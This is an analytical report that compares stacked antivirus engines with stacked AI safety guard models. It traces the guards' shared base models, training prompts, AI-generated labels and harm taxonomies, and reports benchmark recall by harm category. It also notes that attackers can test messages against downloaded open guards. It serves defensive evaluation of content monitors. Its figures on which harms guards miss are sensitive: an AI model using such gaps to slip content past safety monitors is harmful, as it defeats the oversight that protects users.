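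The effect of copying depends on how a deployer combines the verdicts. If a vendor copies a correct detection, its own customers are safer, but anyone already using the first vendor gains nothing from the copy. Copied false alarms do little extra damage under the either-flags rule, because one alarm would have blocked the file anyway. They do much more damage under a voting rule, which protects harmless files only if engines rarely make the same mistake.

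Unrelated vendors can make the same mistake without copying anyone. Zhu and colleagues disguised the code of two harmless programs with tools that criminals use, but that legitimate companies also use to protect their software from copying. About three-quarters of the engines wrongly flagged at least some of the 80 resulting files, and about a quarter flagged more than 70% of them. The researchers suspect that these engines treated the disguise as a sign of malware. All 80 files came from two programs, so the percentages may not hold for other software.

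The daily scans also showed how unstable an either-flags stack can be. When one alarm from any of the 65 engines was enough to label a file malicious, 41.6% of the files switched between safe and malicious at some point during the study. Requiring two alarms reduced this to 3.1%. More than half of all changes by individual engines reversed the next day. Cukier and colleagues had also found that Comodo's engine at some point stopped detecting 139 of the 922 samples after having caught them. Adding engines to an either-flags stack will make its verdict on a borderline file change more often.

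### VirusTotal's rules and its warning about comparisons

A company could free ride on VirusTotal by building a product on other companies' verdicts without contributing a detector. In 2016, VirusTotal began requiring scanning companies that received antivirus results through its API to add their own scanners to the public site. New scanners had to show a certification or reviews from independent testers. These rules limit free riding, but a participating vendor can still see how its competitors judge a file.

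VirusTotal also warns against ranking antivirus products by its results, partly because an engine on VirusTotal may behave differently from the product that customers install. Bishop and colleagues say their VirusTotal data covered only the signature-based part of each product, not the components that watch what a program does when it runs. In *Opening the Blackbox of VirusTotal*, Peng, Yang and colleagues (2019) found that some vendors' own scanners for phishing sites, which imitate real websites to steal passwords, gave different results from their entries on VirusTotal. Haq and colleagues withheld the engines' names to comply with the data's terms of use, so a buyer can't learn from their results which nine did best.

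Copying between engines can also skew test results. If a tester treats the majority verdict as the truth, an engine that follows the majority will score very well, and the first engine to detect a new threat will be marked wrong until most of the others detect it too. Zhu and colleagues avoided this by making their own test files and running each malicious one in a virtual machine to check that it still did damage. Anyone who scores guard models against the consensus of other guard models would face the same problem.

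Testing engines through VirusTotal can also improve their detection, because VirusTotal shares the samples it receives with vendors. The vendors under test had access to every sample the City University researchers submitted, and the study's detection figures for later days partly reflect that access. A new threat that nobody had submitted would probably have got past more engines.

### How far the comparison holds for guards

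A tester can usually tell whether a file is malware by running it. If a program encrypts the user's documents and demands a ransom, an engine that passed it made an error under any vendor's definition. Some cases are less clear. For example, several engines in CloudAV flagged a remote-control tool that a network administrator was using legitimately. Such cases are common for guard models, because whether a text is harmful depends on the deployer's policy. When a second guard flags something that the first passed, it may have caught a miss or may only be applying a broader taxonomy. To measure the gain from a second guard, a deployer therefore has to judge the disputed items by its own policy, which the antivirus studies mostly didn't need to do.

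Files also repeat far more than messages do. Over one month, computers in the CloudAV trial started about 1,300 different programs a total of about 615,000 times. The system could store and reuse each verdict, and an administrator could cancel a false alarm for everyone by approving one file. People rarely send a chatbot exactly the same message twice, so a stack of guards must judge nearly every message from scratch. Each extra guard therefore adds cost to almost every request, and correcting one false alarm does little to prevent the next.

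A second antivirus vendor helped partly by detecting some malware sooner. For malware in CloudAV's collection that McAfee's engine missed at first but later detected, the delay was 48 days on average. A customer with several vendors had to wait only for the fastest one. Detections then spread further as vendors shared them, although the effect was modest in recent data. Haq and colleagues found that the average share of engines catching a new sample rose from 64% to 69% in the first 30 days and then stayed almost level.

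Guard vendors have no exchange of comparable reach for prompts that their products missed. An open guard also stays the same until the vendor releases a new version and the deployer installs it. Two guards are therefore less likely to take turns being first to recognise a new kind of request, and both could keep missing it for months. The lack of an exchange removes one way for vendors to copy each other's errors, but AI-written training labels could provide another.

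Guards from different vendors probably make more similar mistakes than antivirus engines did. A signature engine mostly misses malware that its vendor has not yet seen, and vendors with different customers and sensors see different malware. A guard is a language model that generalises from examples, so it can misclassify a message even when its training data included many similar ones, and another vendor's guard may well misclassify the same wording.

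Yang's measurements on AI agents' actions fit this expectation. An average CloudAV pair was equivalent to about 1.6 independent engines, roughly halfway between complete overlap, which would score about 1.3, and independence. In Yang's tests, two AI judges were equivalent to only 1.2 to 1.4 layers, closer to complete overlap than to independence in every case, but fixed text-matching rules combined with one AI judge were equivalent to 1.9 to 2.1. A detector that works by a different method may therefore be a better partner for a guard than another vendor's language model. However, the rules missed more than half of the dangerous actions in a collection from areas they did not target. Yang's results also count a referral to a human reviewer as a miss, and they come from actions rather than chat messages.

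In both fields, attackers can test their work before using it. A malware author can obtain commercial antivirus products and check a file against each of them. Someone attacking an AI system can download an open guard model and test messages in private, or send them to a hosted service, where the vendor might notice. Most of the malware in the antivirus studies was already in circulation. Zhu and colleagues created new files by disguising known ransomware, but none of the studies measured how well a particular combination of engines detects a file prepared to evade it. Their results are therefore better evidence about ordinary threats than about a determined attacker who knows which products a deployer uses.

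The experience with licensed engines applies most directly to guards. Antivirus buyers could buy the same detector twice because brand names didn't show which engine a product used, and a guard's brand name likewise doesn't identify its base model or the source of its training labels. A deployer can check these before buying, then run both guards on a sample of its own traffic to see whether the second catches anything the first misses. This test is needed because an engine's value depends on what it is paired with, as with ClamAV, a mediocre engine that added a lot to one product and almost nothing to another.

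## What model cards and papers show about the common origins of open guards

The origins of open guards are easier to trace than those of licensed antivirus engines, because the makers of open guards often describe them in research papers and in model cards, the documentation published with a model. A guard's origins include its base model, the prompts and replies in its training data, the labels on those examples and the harm taxonomy used to assign the labels. Two guards can share any one of these and differ in the rest.

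WildGuard draws on models and data from several companies. *WILDGUARD* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) reports that the Allen Institute for AI trained a Mistral AI base model on 86,759 examples to make the guard. OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote many of the prompts and assigned or checked many of the labels. About a tenth of the examples came from Anthropic's public datasets, and eight smaller models, including ones from Meta and OpenAI, wrote replies.

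The table traces 13 guards in the same way. *AEGIS2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025) documents NVIDIA's second generation of guards, *Granite Guardian* (Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2024) documents IBM's first, and *ShieldGemma* (2024) covers Google's guards. Several rows rely on *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026), which compares 14 guards. A dash means that the row's source does not cover the point, not that the maker withheld it.

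| Guard (maker) | Base model | Training examples | Who or what labelled them | Harm categories | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (Meta) | Llama 3.1 8B | Anthropic prompts with Llama replies; other collected and synthetic data | Meta's own testers for the original English data | 14 | Meta |
| Llama Guard 4 (Meta) | Llama 4 Scout, cut down to 12B | Llama Guard 3's text and image data, with additions | Labels carried over with the reused data | 14 | NVIDIA |
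| ShieldGemma (Google) | Gemma 2 | Mostly synthetic, from Gemini; some Anthropic prompts | Three people per example | 6 defined, 4 reported | *ShieldGemma* |
| WildGuard (Allen Institute for AI) | Mistral 7B v0.3 | WildGuardMix | GPT-4; OpenAI's moderation endpoint for 2% | 13 | Rao and colleagues |
| Aegis-Guard (NVIDIA) | Llama Guard | Anthropic prompts with Mistral replies | People | 13, plus "needs caution" | Rao and colleagues |
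| Aegis 2.0 guard (NVIDIA) | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Anthropic and other public prompts; Mistral and Gemma replies | People; three AI models for some replies | 23 | Ghosh and colleagues |
| Granite Guardian (IBM) | Granite 3.0 | Anthropic prompts with Granite and Mixtral replies; synthetic data | Three people per example in the human-labelled part | General harm and six specific types | Padhi and colleagues |
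| Qwen3Guard (Alibaba) | Qwen3 | 1.19 million human-labelled and synthetic examples | People and several Qwen models | 9, including jailbreaks | *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* |
| MD-Judge v0.1 (research team) | Mistral 7B | Public and self-generated questions and answers | – | – | Rao and colleagues |
| DynaGuard (research team) | Qwen3 | – | – | Set at run time | Harsh and colleagues |
| DuoGuard (research team) | Qwen 2.5 | – | – | 12 | Harsh and colleagues |
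| GuardReasoner 3B (research team) | Llama 3.2 | – | – | – | Harsh and colleagues |
| PolyGuard-Qwen-7B (research team) | Qwen, going by its name | – | – | – | *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* |

According to *Opir* (2026), NVIDIA has renamed the Aegis 2.0 data as the Nemotron Content Safety Dataset v2. *Opir* links this dataset to the guards now called Llama 3.1 Nemotron Safety Guard.

### Base models

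Nine of the 13 guards are built on Meta's Llama or Alibaba's Qwen. A deployer who picked Qwen3Guard and DynaGuard because they have different makers would have two guards built on Qwen3.

A guard can get much of its ability to detect harmful content from its base model. Ghosh and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B Instruct before any guard training, giving it only a list of harm categories, and it averaged an F1 of 0.74 across four tests. Training on Aegis 2.0 raised that to about 0.80. The base model's gaps may also remain after guard training. Meta warns that Llama 3.1's original training may limit Llama Guard 3's common sense, language ability and coverage of the policy. For example, if Llama 3.1 never learned a slang name for a drug, a guard built from it probably won't recognise the name unless the guard's training examples include it.

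The closest relationship in the table is between Aegis-Guard and Llama Guard. NVIDIA started from Meta's finished guard rather than a general language model and trained a small set of added parameters on its own examples. Aegis-Guard therefore began with everything Llama Guard had learned, including any mistakes.

Guards with a common starting point can still differ widely, as these two did in tests by Rao and colleagues. On a test drawn from NVIDIA's own data, the stricter version of Aegis-Guard scored an F1 of 0.85, compared with 0.74 for Llama Guard. On replies to XSTest, a question set that includes many harmless questions that sound dangerous, it scored 0.53, compared with 0.82 for Llama Guard. Both misses and false alarms lower F1, so these scores can't be used to tell how many misses the two guards share.

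The family name only roughly indicates how much two guards share. Meta trained Llama Guard 3 from the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, while NVIDIA's second-generation guard started from the version Meta had already trained to follow instructions. Llama Guard 4 is less closely related to either. Meta built it from Llama 4 Scout, which contains seventeen sub-networks called experts. Meta kept the one that processes all the text and removed the sixteen that each process only some of it.

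One product name can also cover different base models. Rao and colleagues describe MD-Judge v0.1 as a Mistral model, while Harsh and colleagues list MD-Judge under InternLM2. The two groups probably used different versions, so a deployer needs to check the exact release.

### Labels from other models and other guards

WildGuardMix, the dataset built for WildGuard, relies on GPT-4's judgements. After the smaller models had written replies, GPT-4 labelled each example for harm and refusal, and Rao and colleagues moved examples that did not match their intended category. They then had people check 500 examples from the dataset. The people agreed with 92% of GPT-4's labels for prompt harm and 95% for refusal, but only 82% for reply harm. Some of the remaining 18% are probably judgement calls, because people labelling WildGuard's test set agreed only moderately with each other about replies.

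OpenAI's moderation endpoint labelled a much smaller part of WildGuard's training data, 1,888 prompts from logs of real chatbot conversations, half as harmful and half as benign. The endpoint scored an F1 of only 0.25 on ToxicChat, another set of real user prompts, so some of the prompts it labelled benign may well be harmful. But the 1,888 prompts make up only about 2% of the training data, and an earlier version of the endpoint labelled them. A deployer who pairs WildGuard with OpenAI's endpoint should probably worry more about GPT-4's larger role.

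NVIDIA used a less direct method for Aegis 2.0. Its annotators judged whole conversations. If most of them called a conversation safe, NVIDIA labelled both the prompt and the reply safe. If most called it unsafe, NVIDIA labelled the prompt unsafe, but the reply could still have been a proper refusal, so its label was decided by a vote among three AI models: Mixtral 8x22B and Mistral NeMo, both from Mistral AI, and Google's Gemma 2 27B.

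Ghosh and colleagues chose this jury and its instructions by comparing candidates' verdicts with WildGuard's on 2,000 examples. WildGuard's licence kept them from using its labels directly. GPT-4's judgements had helped train WildGuard, and WildGuard's verdicts then helped determine which models labelled replies for NVIDIA. GPT-4's influence probably weakened along the way, since the jurors gave their own verdicts. The paper shows that this chain exists, but not how many of GPT-4's errors carried over into NVIDIA's labels.

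Two of the jury's three models came from the same company, Mistral AI, so if both made the same error, they would outvote the third. NVIDIA considered including its own Nemotron-4 340B but left it out because its verdicts correlated strongly with those of both Mistral models. Another Mistral model, Mistral 7B, had written most of the replies the jury judged.

An experiment in the same paper shows how much a guard depends on the source of its labels. The researchers trained one version on the jury's labels for replies and another on WildGuard's, keeping the base model and the text the same. On XSTest replies, the version with the jury's labels scored an F1 of 0.88 and the version with WildGuard's scored 0.93, close to WildGuard's own 0.95. When they instead gave each reply the label of its whole conversation, the score fell to 0.52. A guard clearly learns much of the labeller's skill from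 its labels. It plausibly learns the labeller's particular misses too, but average scores can't show whether it does.

Alibaba had several versions of its own Qwen model vote on the labels for Qwen3Guard, and the result matched a human-labelled check set with an F1 above 0.9. Models trained on one half of the data then corrected the labels in the other half, with Qwen3-32B as the teacher. Voting removes errors that one version makes alone, but not errors that all the versions share. Qwen3Guard is also built on a Qwen base model, so a blind spot common to the family could enter through both the base model and the labels.

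Human labelling keeps a guard from inheriting another model's judgments, but AI models can still influence which examples people see. Google used its older Gemma 1 model to choose examples for people to label, favouring those on which Gemma 1 was least certain. It also kept a tenth of the examples on which the model was confident, in case some of those judgments were wrong. IBM's second round of labelling concentrated on 1,000 examples on which an early version of Granite Guardian was uncertain. Favouring uncertain examples makes good use of people's time, but they are less likely to see and correct a harmful message that the model confidently classifies as safe.

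Annotators at different vendors may also resemble each other. IBM's 18 listed annotators and NVIDIA's team of 12 all lived in the United States. Separate teams like these can still make similar judgements about, for example, an insult that is serious only in another country.

### Anthropic's prompts in five makers' guards

Anthropic published two related collections of conversations in 2022. HH-RLHF records which of two AI replies people preferred, and the red-teaming dataset contains people's attempts to provoke harmful replies. Guard makers have mainly used the opening messages, which include thousands of ready-made harmful and borderline requests.

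Meta was an early user. For its 2023 paper *Llama Guard*, it took the first message of each conversation, generated new replies with its own Llama models, and had in-house testers label the results. The resulting dataset had 13,997 prompts and replies. The paper cites the red-teaming study as the source, while the later model card for Llama Guard 3 cites HH-RLHF, so the exact source of even a well-documented dataset can be hard to trace.

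Llama Guard 2's training set started from the same data, Llama Guard 3 reused the English part of that data, and Llama Guard 4 reused the data from Llama Guard 3.

NVIDIA trained Aegis-Guard on 10,798 prompts from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. Aegis-Guard started from Llama Guard, which Meta had already trained on Anthropic prompts, so Anthropic's data influenced it twice. Of the 9,491 Anthropic prompts that the Allen Institute for AI put into WildGuardMix, 3,099 came from NVIDIA's training set. NVIDIA used HH-RLHF again for Aegis 2.0, along with three other public collections.

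Google added 14,000 HH-RLHF examples to 120,000 synthetic ones and selected 10,500 from the combined pool for training. IBM paired HH-RLHF prompts with new replies to make its first 7,000 human-labelled examples, and took the 1,000 uncertain examples from the same source. At least five makers have therefore used Anthropic's prompts to develop their guards.

Each maker relabelled Anthropic's prompts under its own policy, so these guards share a limited range of requests but not the labels. Kinds of abuse that appeared after 2022 are missing from this shared data. That matters most for the original Llama Guard, which took nearly all its prompts from Anthropic, and less for WildGuard, which took nine-tenths of its examples from elsewhere. NVIDIA's first Aegis test set and the BeaverTails test set also draw on Anthropic's prompts, so good scores on them may partly reflect training on prompts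 from the same source.

### Training datasets that many guards reuse

BeaverTails is a collection of questions and answers that people labelled under 14 harm categories. Many of its questions come from Anthropic's red-teaming data, and Alpaca 7B, an early Llama-based chat model, generated the answers. The dataset's creators used it to train a guard called BeaverDam. *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a safety model that draws on BeaverTails, WildGuardMix and Aegis 2.0. All three contain Anthropic prompts, so combining them adds less variety than combining three unrelated datasets would.

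Licences affect which datasets a vendor can use. Ghosh and colleagues note that WildGuardMix is restricted for commercial use because it was created with GPT-4, and that BeaverTails has a similar problem because it relies on Alpaca, which was trained on output from OpenAI models. NVIDIA released Aegis 2.0 partly to give companies an alternative. These restrictions may keep some commercial guards free of GPT-4's labels, but they also give vendors a reason to choose the same few permissively licensed datasets.

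LR-Guard shows how much the choice of dataset matters. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) reports three versions of this guard, all built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Each was trained on a different dataset, with help from a teacher guard trained on the same data. The table gives their F1 scores for harmful prompts.

| LR-Guard's training data | Aegis test | WildGuard test | ToxicChat test |
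|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis 2.0 | 88.0 | 82.9 | 70.4 |
| WildGuardMix | 82.3 | 88.9 | 69.3 |
| ToxicChat | 79.4 | 73.8 | 83.7 |

Each version did best on the test that matched its training data, by about 6 to 13 points. A separate guard, LEG, showed a similar pattern when trained on WildGuardMix, scoring 81.6 on the Aegis test and 87.7 on WildGuard's. So two guards with different names and designs can have much the same strengths if they were trained on the same dataset, and one design can produce quite different guards when the training data changes.

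Part of each gap probably comes from definitions, because a guard trained on WildGuardMix learns the same boundary between safe and unsafe that the WildGuardMix test uses. The scores also don't show whether LEG and LR-Guard missed the same prompts.

### What the harm taxonomies cover

Llama Guard has 14 categories: 13 hazards from MLCommons and one that Meta added for abuse of code interpreters. NVIDIA's 23 categories include 12 core harms, 9 finer ones that NVIDIA added after its annotators described harms missing from the list, "other", and "needs caution" for unclear cases. Google trained ShieldGemma on six harms but reported results for only four: sexual content, hate speech, harassment and dangerous content.

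| Harm | Llama Guard 3 and 4 | NVIDIA's Aegis 2.0 | ShieldGemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Harassment and threats | Only as crimes, such as intimidation or sexual harassment | Yes, as two categories | Yes |
| Suicide and self-harm | Yes, including eating disorders | Yes | Within dangerous content |
| Sexual abuse of children | Yes | Yes | No separate category |
| Fraud | Within non-violent crimes | Yes | No |
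| Hacking and malware | Within non-violent crimes, plus code-interpreter abuse | Yes | No |
| Privacy | Yes | Yes | No |
| Copyright | Yes | Yes | No |
| Medical, legal or financial advice | Yes | Yes, as "unauthorized advice" | No |
| Political misinformation | Only false information about elections | Yes, with conspiracy theories | No |
| Defamation | Yes | No separate category | No |
| Profanity | No | Yes | Defined, but not reported |

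The first two lists overlap because NVIDIA built its core categories from those in existing schemes, including Llama Guard's, MLCommons's and the one behind OpenAI's moderation endpoint. Borrowing categories makes guards easier to compare, but it can also carry over gaps. Annotators' free-text descriptions helped NVIDIA find some of these gaps, such as fraud, malware and manipulation.

WildGuard's taxonomy includes emotional over-reliance on a chatbot, but none of the three lists has a category for it. Other harms fall under categories with vague limits. Qwen3Guard groups discrimination, harassment, threats, defamation and extremism under "unethical acts", and IBM defines unethical behaviour as actions that violate moral or legal standards. Two guards with such categories could both nominally cover defamation but classify the same rumour differently.

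Similar category names can also hide a shared gap. Suppose a user tells a chatbot that they want to die, and the chatbot changes the subject. Meta's 2023 policy counted any reply without links to health resources as a violation. Llama Guard 3's definition covers only replies that enable, encourage or endorse self-harm. Qwen3Guard's covers advocacy, encouragement and details of methods, and ShieldGemma's mentions instructions for suicide. All three guards could correctly pass the reply under their own policies. A deployer who wants to catch such replies would gain little by adding a second guard from this group with its standard policy.

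Some of these gaps are easy to fill. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* explains how a deployer can rewrite the category descriptions that Llama Guard receives with each message. But the guard will have seen few or no training examples for a new category, so its performance on that category needs testing.

A guard's taxonomy can also include categories with few training examples. Only 89 of the 13,997 prompts in the original Llama Guard dataset concerned suicide and self-harm. Ghosh and colleagues found that WildGuardMix had little coverage of the same subject or of the sexual abuse of children, and acknowledged that their own Aegis 2.0 dataset needed more examples of child sexual content and threats. A shortage of examples is a reason to test a guard on a harm, but it doesn't reliably predict that the guard will miss it. Harsh and colleagues found self-harm the easiest of eight categories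 for guards to detect, perhaps because the base models already recognised the subject.

### What the documents leave out

Meta has not released the data behind the Llama Guard models. The Llama Guard 3 card mentions added human and synthetic data for new languages and tools but does not itemise it, and identifies the source of some prompts only as "an LLM". The training data for Google's ShieldGemma and for MD-Judge v0.1 is also closed. Alibaba describes its labelling in detail but does not name the sources of the seed prompts that Qwen models used to generate more. Those seeds could include Anthropic's prompts or be entirely new.

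Documents about a guard also include little information about its base model's training data. The training data for Llama, Qwen and Mistral models may include many of the same web pages, which would give guards built on different bases some common gaps. Providers of hosted services usually disclose even less.

Developers that disclose more about their guards' origins look more reliant on shared sources than those that disclose less. WildGuard and NVIDIA's guards have the most documented links partly because their papers list sources, including the number of prompts. More links might appear if Meta or Alibaba published the same detail. Documented links are good evidence of shared sources, though their absence is only weak evidence of independence.

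The documents are most useful to deployers for choosing which pairs of guards to test first. Llama Guard 3 and NVIDIA's Aegis 2.0 guard have closely related base models, prompts from Anthropic and overlapping taxonomies. IBM's Granite Guardian and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard have base models from different companies, and people labelled much of Granite Guardian's data while Qwen models labelled much of Qwen3Guard's. If common origins cause common misses, the first pair should have a higher failure correlation than the second on the same requests. That result would still need careful interpretation, because the pairs differ in several ways. A cleaner test would be to train guards that differ only in their base model, or only in their labels, and count the requests that both guards in each pair miss.

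## What single-model benchmarks show about the harms guards miss

Most published benchmarks score each guard separately and don't count the requests that two guards both miss. They can still show whether guards from different vendors are weak on the same kinds of harm. Harsh and colleagues ran their 14 open guards on 79,331 English prompts, of which 43,393 were harmful. The false positive rates in the table follow from their published recall and precision.

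| Guard | Recall | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 4B | 84% | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 Nemotron Safety Guard | 77% | 31% |
| WildGuard | 74% | 33% |
| MD-Judge | 71% | 31% |
| Granite Guardian | 69% | 25% |
| DynaGuard | 67% | 24% |
| DuoGuard | 64% | 24% |
| EthicalEye | 60% | 36% |
| PoliteGuard | 59% | 54% |
| GuardReasoner | 51% | 22% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 45% | 12% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 33% | 11% |
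| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 25% | 7% |
| MetaHateBERT | 16% | 10% |

Recall varies partly because some guards flag prompts more readily than others, whether or not the prompts are harmful. PoliteGuard, a small Intel classifier for rudeness, flagged nearly as many harmless prompts as harmful ones, so its classifications were little better than chance.

Qwen3Guard's lead depends heavily on its middle verdict, "controversial", which the researchers counted as harmful. If "controversial" counts as safe, Qwen3Guard flags only about 7% of harmless prompts, the same as gpt-oss-safeguard, but its recall falls to 47% and its lead over gpt-oss-safeguard shrinks from 59 percentage points to 22. The score for gpt-oss-safeguard also depends on the policies the researchers wrote for it.

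### Which harms most guards miss

| Harm | Average recall | Best guard | Llama Guard 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 78% | MD-Judge, 99% | 82% |
| Violence | 71% | MD-Judge, 99% | 81% |
| Hate speech | 62% | Qwen3Guard, 89% | 33% |
| Sexual content | 59% | Qwen3Guard, 89% | 30% |
| Health misinformation | 57% | MD-Judge, 86% | 57% |
| Harassment | 54% | EthicalEye, 90% | 19% |
| Profanity | 51% | EthicalEye, 92% | 12% |
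| Threats | 43% | Qwen3Guard, 73% | 21% |

Threats are the closest thing to a weakness shared by all the guards. Even the best guard caught only 73% of them, while in every other category at least one guard caught 85% or more.

Llama Guard 4 missed 19% of harmful prompts in what Harsh and colleagues call explicit categories and 83% in implicit ones. The first figure matches its average for violence and suicide, and the second matches its average for harassment, profanity and threats. The researchers suggest that the guard relies on keywords, but such a guard should catch profanity most easily, and Llama Guard 4 missed 88% of it. A more likely explanation is its taxonomy, which has no category for profanity and covers harassment only when it amounts to a crime. The taxonomy can't fully explain the misses, though, because the guard also missed two-thirds of the hate speech, which the taxonomy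 does cover.

Different guards lead the table for different harms, which is a reason to combine them. MD-Judge missed 1% of violent prompts and 57% of profane ones, while EthicalEye, a small open toxicity classifier, missed 81% of violent prompts but only 8% of profane ones. If a prompt were blocked whenever either model flagged it, the pair would miss at most 1% of the violent prompts and 8% of the profane ones. They would also block between 36% and 67% of the harmless prompts, depending on how much their false alarms overlap.

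WildGuard and Granite Guardian are a more realistic pair. WildGuard missed 30% of the harassment and 44% of the profanity, while Granite Guardian missed 46% and 17%. Together they would miss at most 30% of the harassment and 17% of the profanity. The guaranteed gain is small for threats, because WildGuard missed 42% of them and Granite Guardian missed 48%.

Qwen3Guard had the highest recall overall, but it missed 70 of the 154 prompts from StrongREJECT, a collection of plainly forbidden requests. Five other guards missed none of them. One of the five was DynaGuard, which is also built on Qwen3, so two guards with the same base model can differ sharply on the same prompts. Qwen3Guard caught everything in HarmBench, a similar collection, so its StrongREJECT result is odd, and a fault in the test run might explain it.

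### Labels from another vendor's classifier

Google's Perspective API, a hosted service that scores text for toxicity, supplied the labels for 85% of the benchmark's items. These items come from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentences split into an opening and a continuation, and make up 73% of the harmful prompts and all of the harmless ones. The benchmark therefore partly measures how closely each guard agrees with Perspective. EthicalEye caught 71% of the harmful items from RealToxicityPrompts, but only 31% of those from BeaverTails, which people labelled.

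The labels also cover text that the guards never saw. Harsh and colleagues averaged Perspective's scores for the opening and the continuation on each of seven dimensions and treated an item as harmful if the highest average was above 0.5, but they gave the guards only the opening. If a harmless opening scored 0.2 and its violent continuation 0.9, the average would be 0.55, and a guard that correctly passed the opening would be marked as missing a harmful item. BeaverTails has a similar problem because its safety labels apply to question-answer pairs (*BeaverTails*), and the guards saw only the questions.

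Such labeling errors matter particularly for vendor diversity. If a harmless prompt is labeled harmful, every accurate guard will appear to miss it. Anyone who used these labels to count joint misses would count too many, and might wrongly conclude that the guards share a weakness.

The order of the categories is uncertain for the same reason. Most of the threats come from RealToxicityPrompts, while all 173 suicide prompts come from BeaverTails. Llama Guard 4 caught 63% of the harmful items from BeaverTails and 22% of those from RealToxicityPrompts, so threats may seem hard to catch partly because of the dataset they came from.

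Borderline scores explain only some of this difference. About three-quarters of the harmful items from RealToxicityPrompts had Perspective scores between 0.5 and 0.7. If only items above 0.7 count as harmful, Llama Guard 4's recall on this source rises to about 29%, based on the reported results at that cut-off. It still passed most of the text that Perspective scored as clearly toxic, perhaps because much of that text is rude but doesn't break Meta's policy.

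Perspective will close after December 31, 2026, according to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, and nobody will be able to rescore the texts with it after that. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, 2026) draws lessons from the closure for research that used the service for measurement.

### Other tests, other weak spots

Harsh and colleagues found self-harm the easiest category, but *BELLS-O* (2026) did not. It tested guards on 100 harmful exchanges per category and had them judge the replies. WildGuard caught 82% of the self-harm exchanges and 96% of those about cyberattacks, while Llama Guard 4 caught 64% and 86%. Hate speech was a more consistent weakness. Qwen3Guard, WildGuard and NVIDIA's guard each caught 83% to 85% of the hate speech exchanges, compared with at least 97% of those about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Llama Guard 4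 caught only 42% of the hate speech exchanges.

Both benchmarks use general harm categories. Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) instead built *GUARDSET-X* from more than 150 policy documents in eight domains, such as finance, law and social media. They used GPT-4o to extract over 1,000 rules. Lightly restricted language models then wrote examples that broke each rule, along with harmless counterparts on the same subject. The benchmark, also called Poly-Guard, has over 100,000 items. The table shows the recall of five of the 19 guards they tested.

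| Guard | Messaging | Finance | Law | Code generation | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3B | 82% | 86% | 74% | 55% | 90% |
| WildGuard | 85% | 77% | 64% | 50% | 86% |
| MD-Judge 2 | 72% | 63% | 50% | 45% | 90% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 55% | 61% | 66% | 29% | 76% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 30% | 1% | 2% | 23% | 52% |

None of the 19 guards caught more than 56% of the harmful items in the code generation domain, which includes insecure programming patterns and biased code. Most harm taxonomies leave these out. A deployer who needs to catch such code would probably gain more from a specialized tool than from another general guard.

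Different guards led in different domains, often by small margins. WildGuard's recall was 2 to 5 points higher than Granite Guardian 3B's on social media, and lower in finance, law and code generation. These scores imply only a small minimum gain from adding WildGuard to Granite Guardian. The actual gain could be larger if the two guards miss different items within each domain, but the published scores don't show whether they do.

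High recall can again be misleading. Llama Guard 2 had the highest recall in law, at 87%, but its F1 score implies that it also flagged about 92% of the harmless legal items. Granite Guardian 3B caught 74% of the harmful items and flagged about 11% of the harmless ones.

A newer version of a guard can also perform worse on some rules. Kang and colleagues found that Llama Guard's average F1 on Instagram's policies rose from 0.29 in its first version to 0.61 in its fourth. But on rules drawn from the EU's data protection law, recall fell from 25% for the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 to 3% for Llama Guard 4. A deployer who chose a second guard to cover the first one's gaps would need to check the pair again after an upgrade.

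A guard's score on one benchmark is a poor guide to its performance on others, as ShieldGemma 2B's results show. It caught 45% of the harmful prompts collected by Harsh and colleagues and none of the harmful finance or law items in GuardSet-X. Yet *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) found that it blocked over 98% of harmful medical requests while wrongly blocking only 1.3% of harmless ones. The tests covered different subjects, but they also defined harm and set up the guard differently.

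### A comparison made with a guard vendor

Artificial Analysis made its 2026 comparison in partnership with NVIDIA, whose own guards were among those tested, including the model described in *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Model* (2026). Artificial Analysis says it worked independently, and it published its prompts, so others can repeat the test. The partnership is still a reason to look closely at the choice of datasets and the scoring.

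The test used 7,232 prompts: 5,083 from ToxicChat, 1,699 from WildGuardTest and 450 from XSTest. The headline score is the average of a guard's F1 on the three sets, so one XSTest prompt counts about 11 times as much as one from ToxicChat. F1 also depends on how common unsafe prompts are. A guard with 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate would score about 0.92 on XSTest, where 44% of the prompts are unsafe, and about 0.70 on ToxicChat, where roughly 7% are. Artificial Analysis also reports recall and specificity separately, which a deployer can apply to its own traffic more easily than an average F1.

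The Allen Institute for AI made both WildGuard and one of the three test sets. It trained WildGuard on the companion training set, which gave WildGuard an advantage that most of the other guards lacked.

### When guards have trained on the test

A benchmark score is contaminated if the model's training data included the test items or close variants of them. Such a score can overstate how well a guard will handle new requests. *Benchmarks & Model Cards* explains that the documentation for Mozilla.ai's any-guardrail library puts a warning flag beside a score if the guard trained on that benchmark's dataset. The table gives F1 scores from five of the library's pages: *WildGuard*, *Nemotron Content Safety*, *PolyGuard*, *Qwen3Guard* and *DuoGuard*.

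| Guard | WildGuardMix | Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 0.956 (flagged) | 0.861 |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | 0.888 | 0.853 (flagged) |
| PolyGuard | 0.966 | 0.855 |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.969 | 0.863 |
| DuoGuard | 0.875 | 0.811 |

A missing flag doesn't prove that a score is free of training overlap. PolyGuard, a multilingual guard unrelated to the Poly-Guard benchmark, has no flag for WildGuardMix, but *Opir* describes PolyGuard's training data as building on that dataset. Qwen3Guard, which has the highest WildGuardMix score, also has no flag. *TRACE* (2026) lists Qwen3Guard's training data as in-house, so outsiders can't check it.

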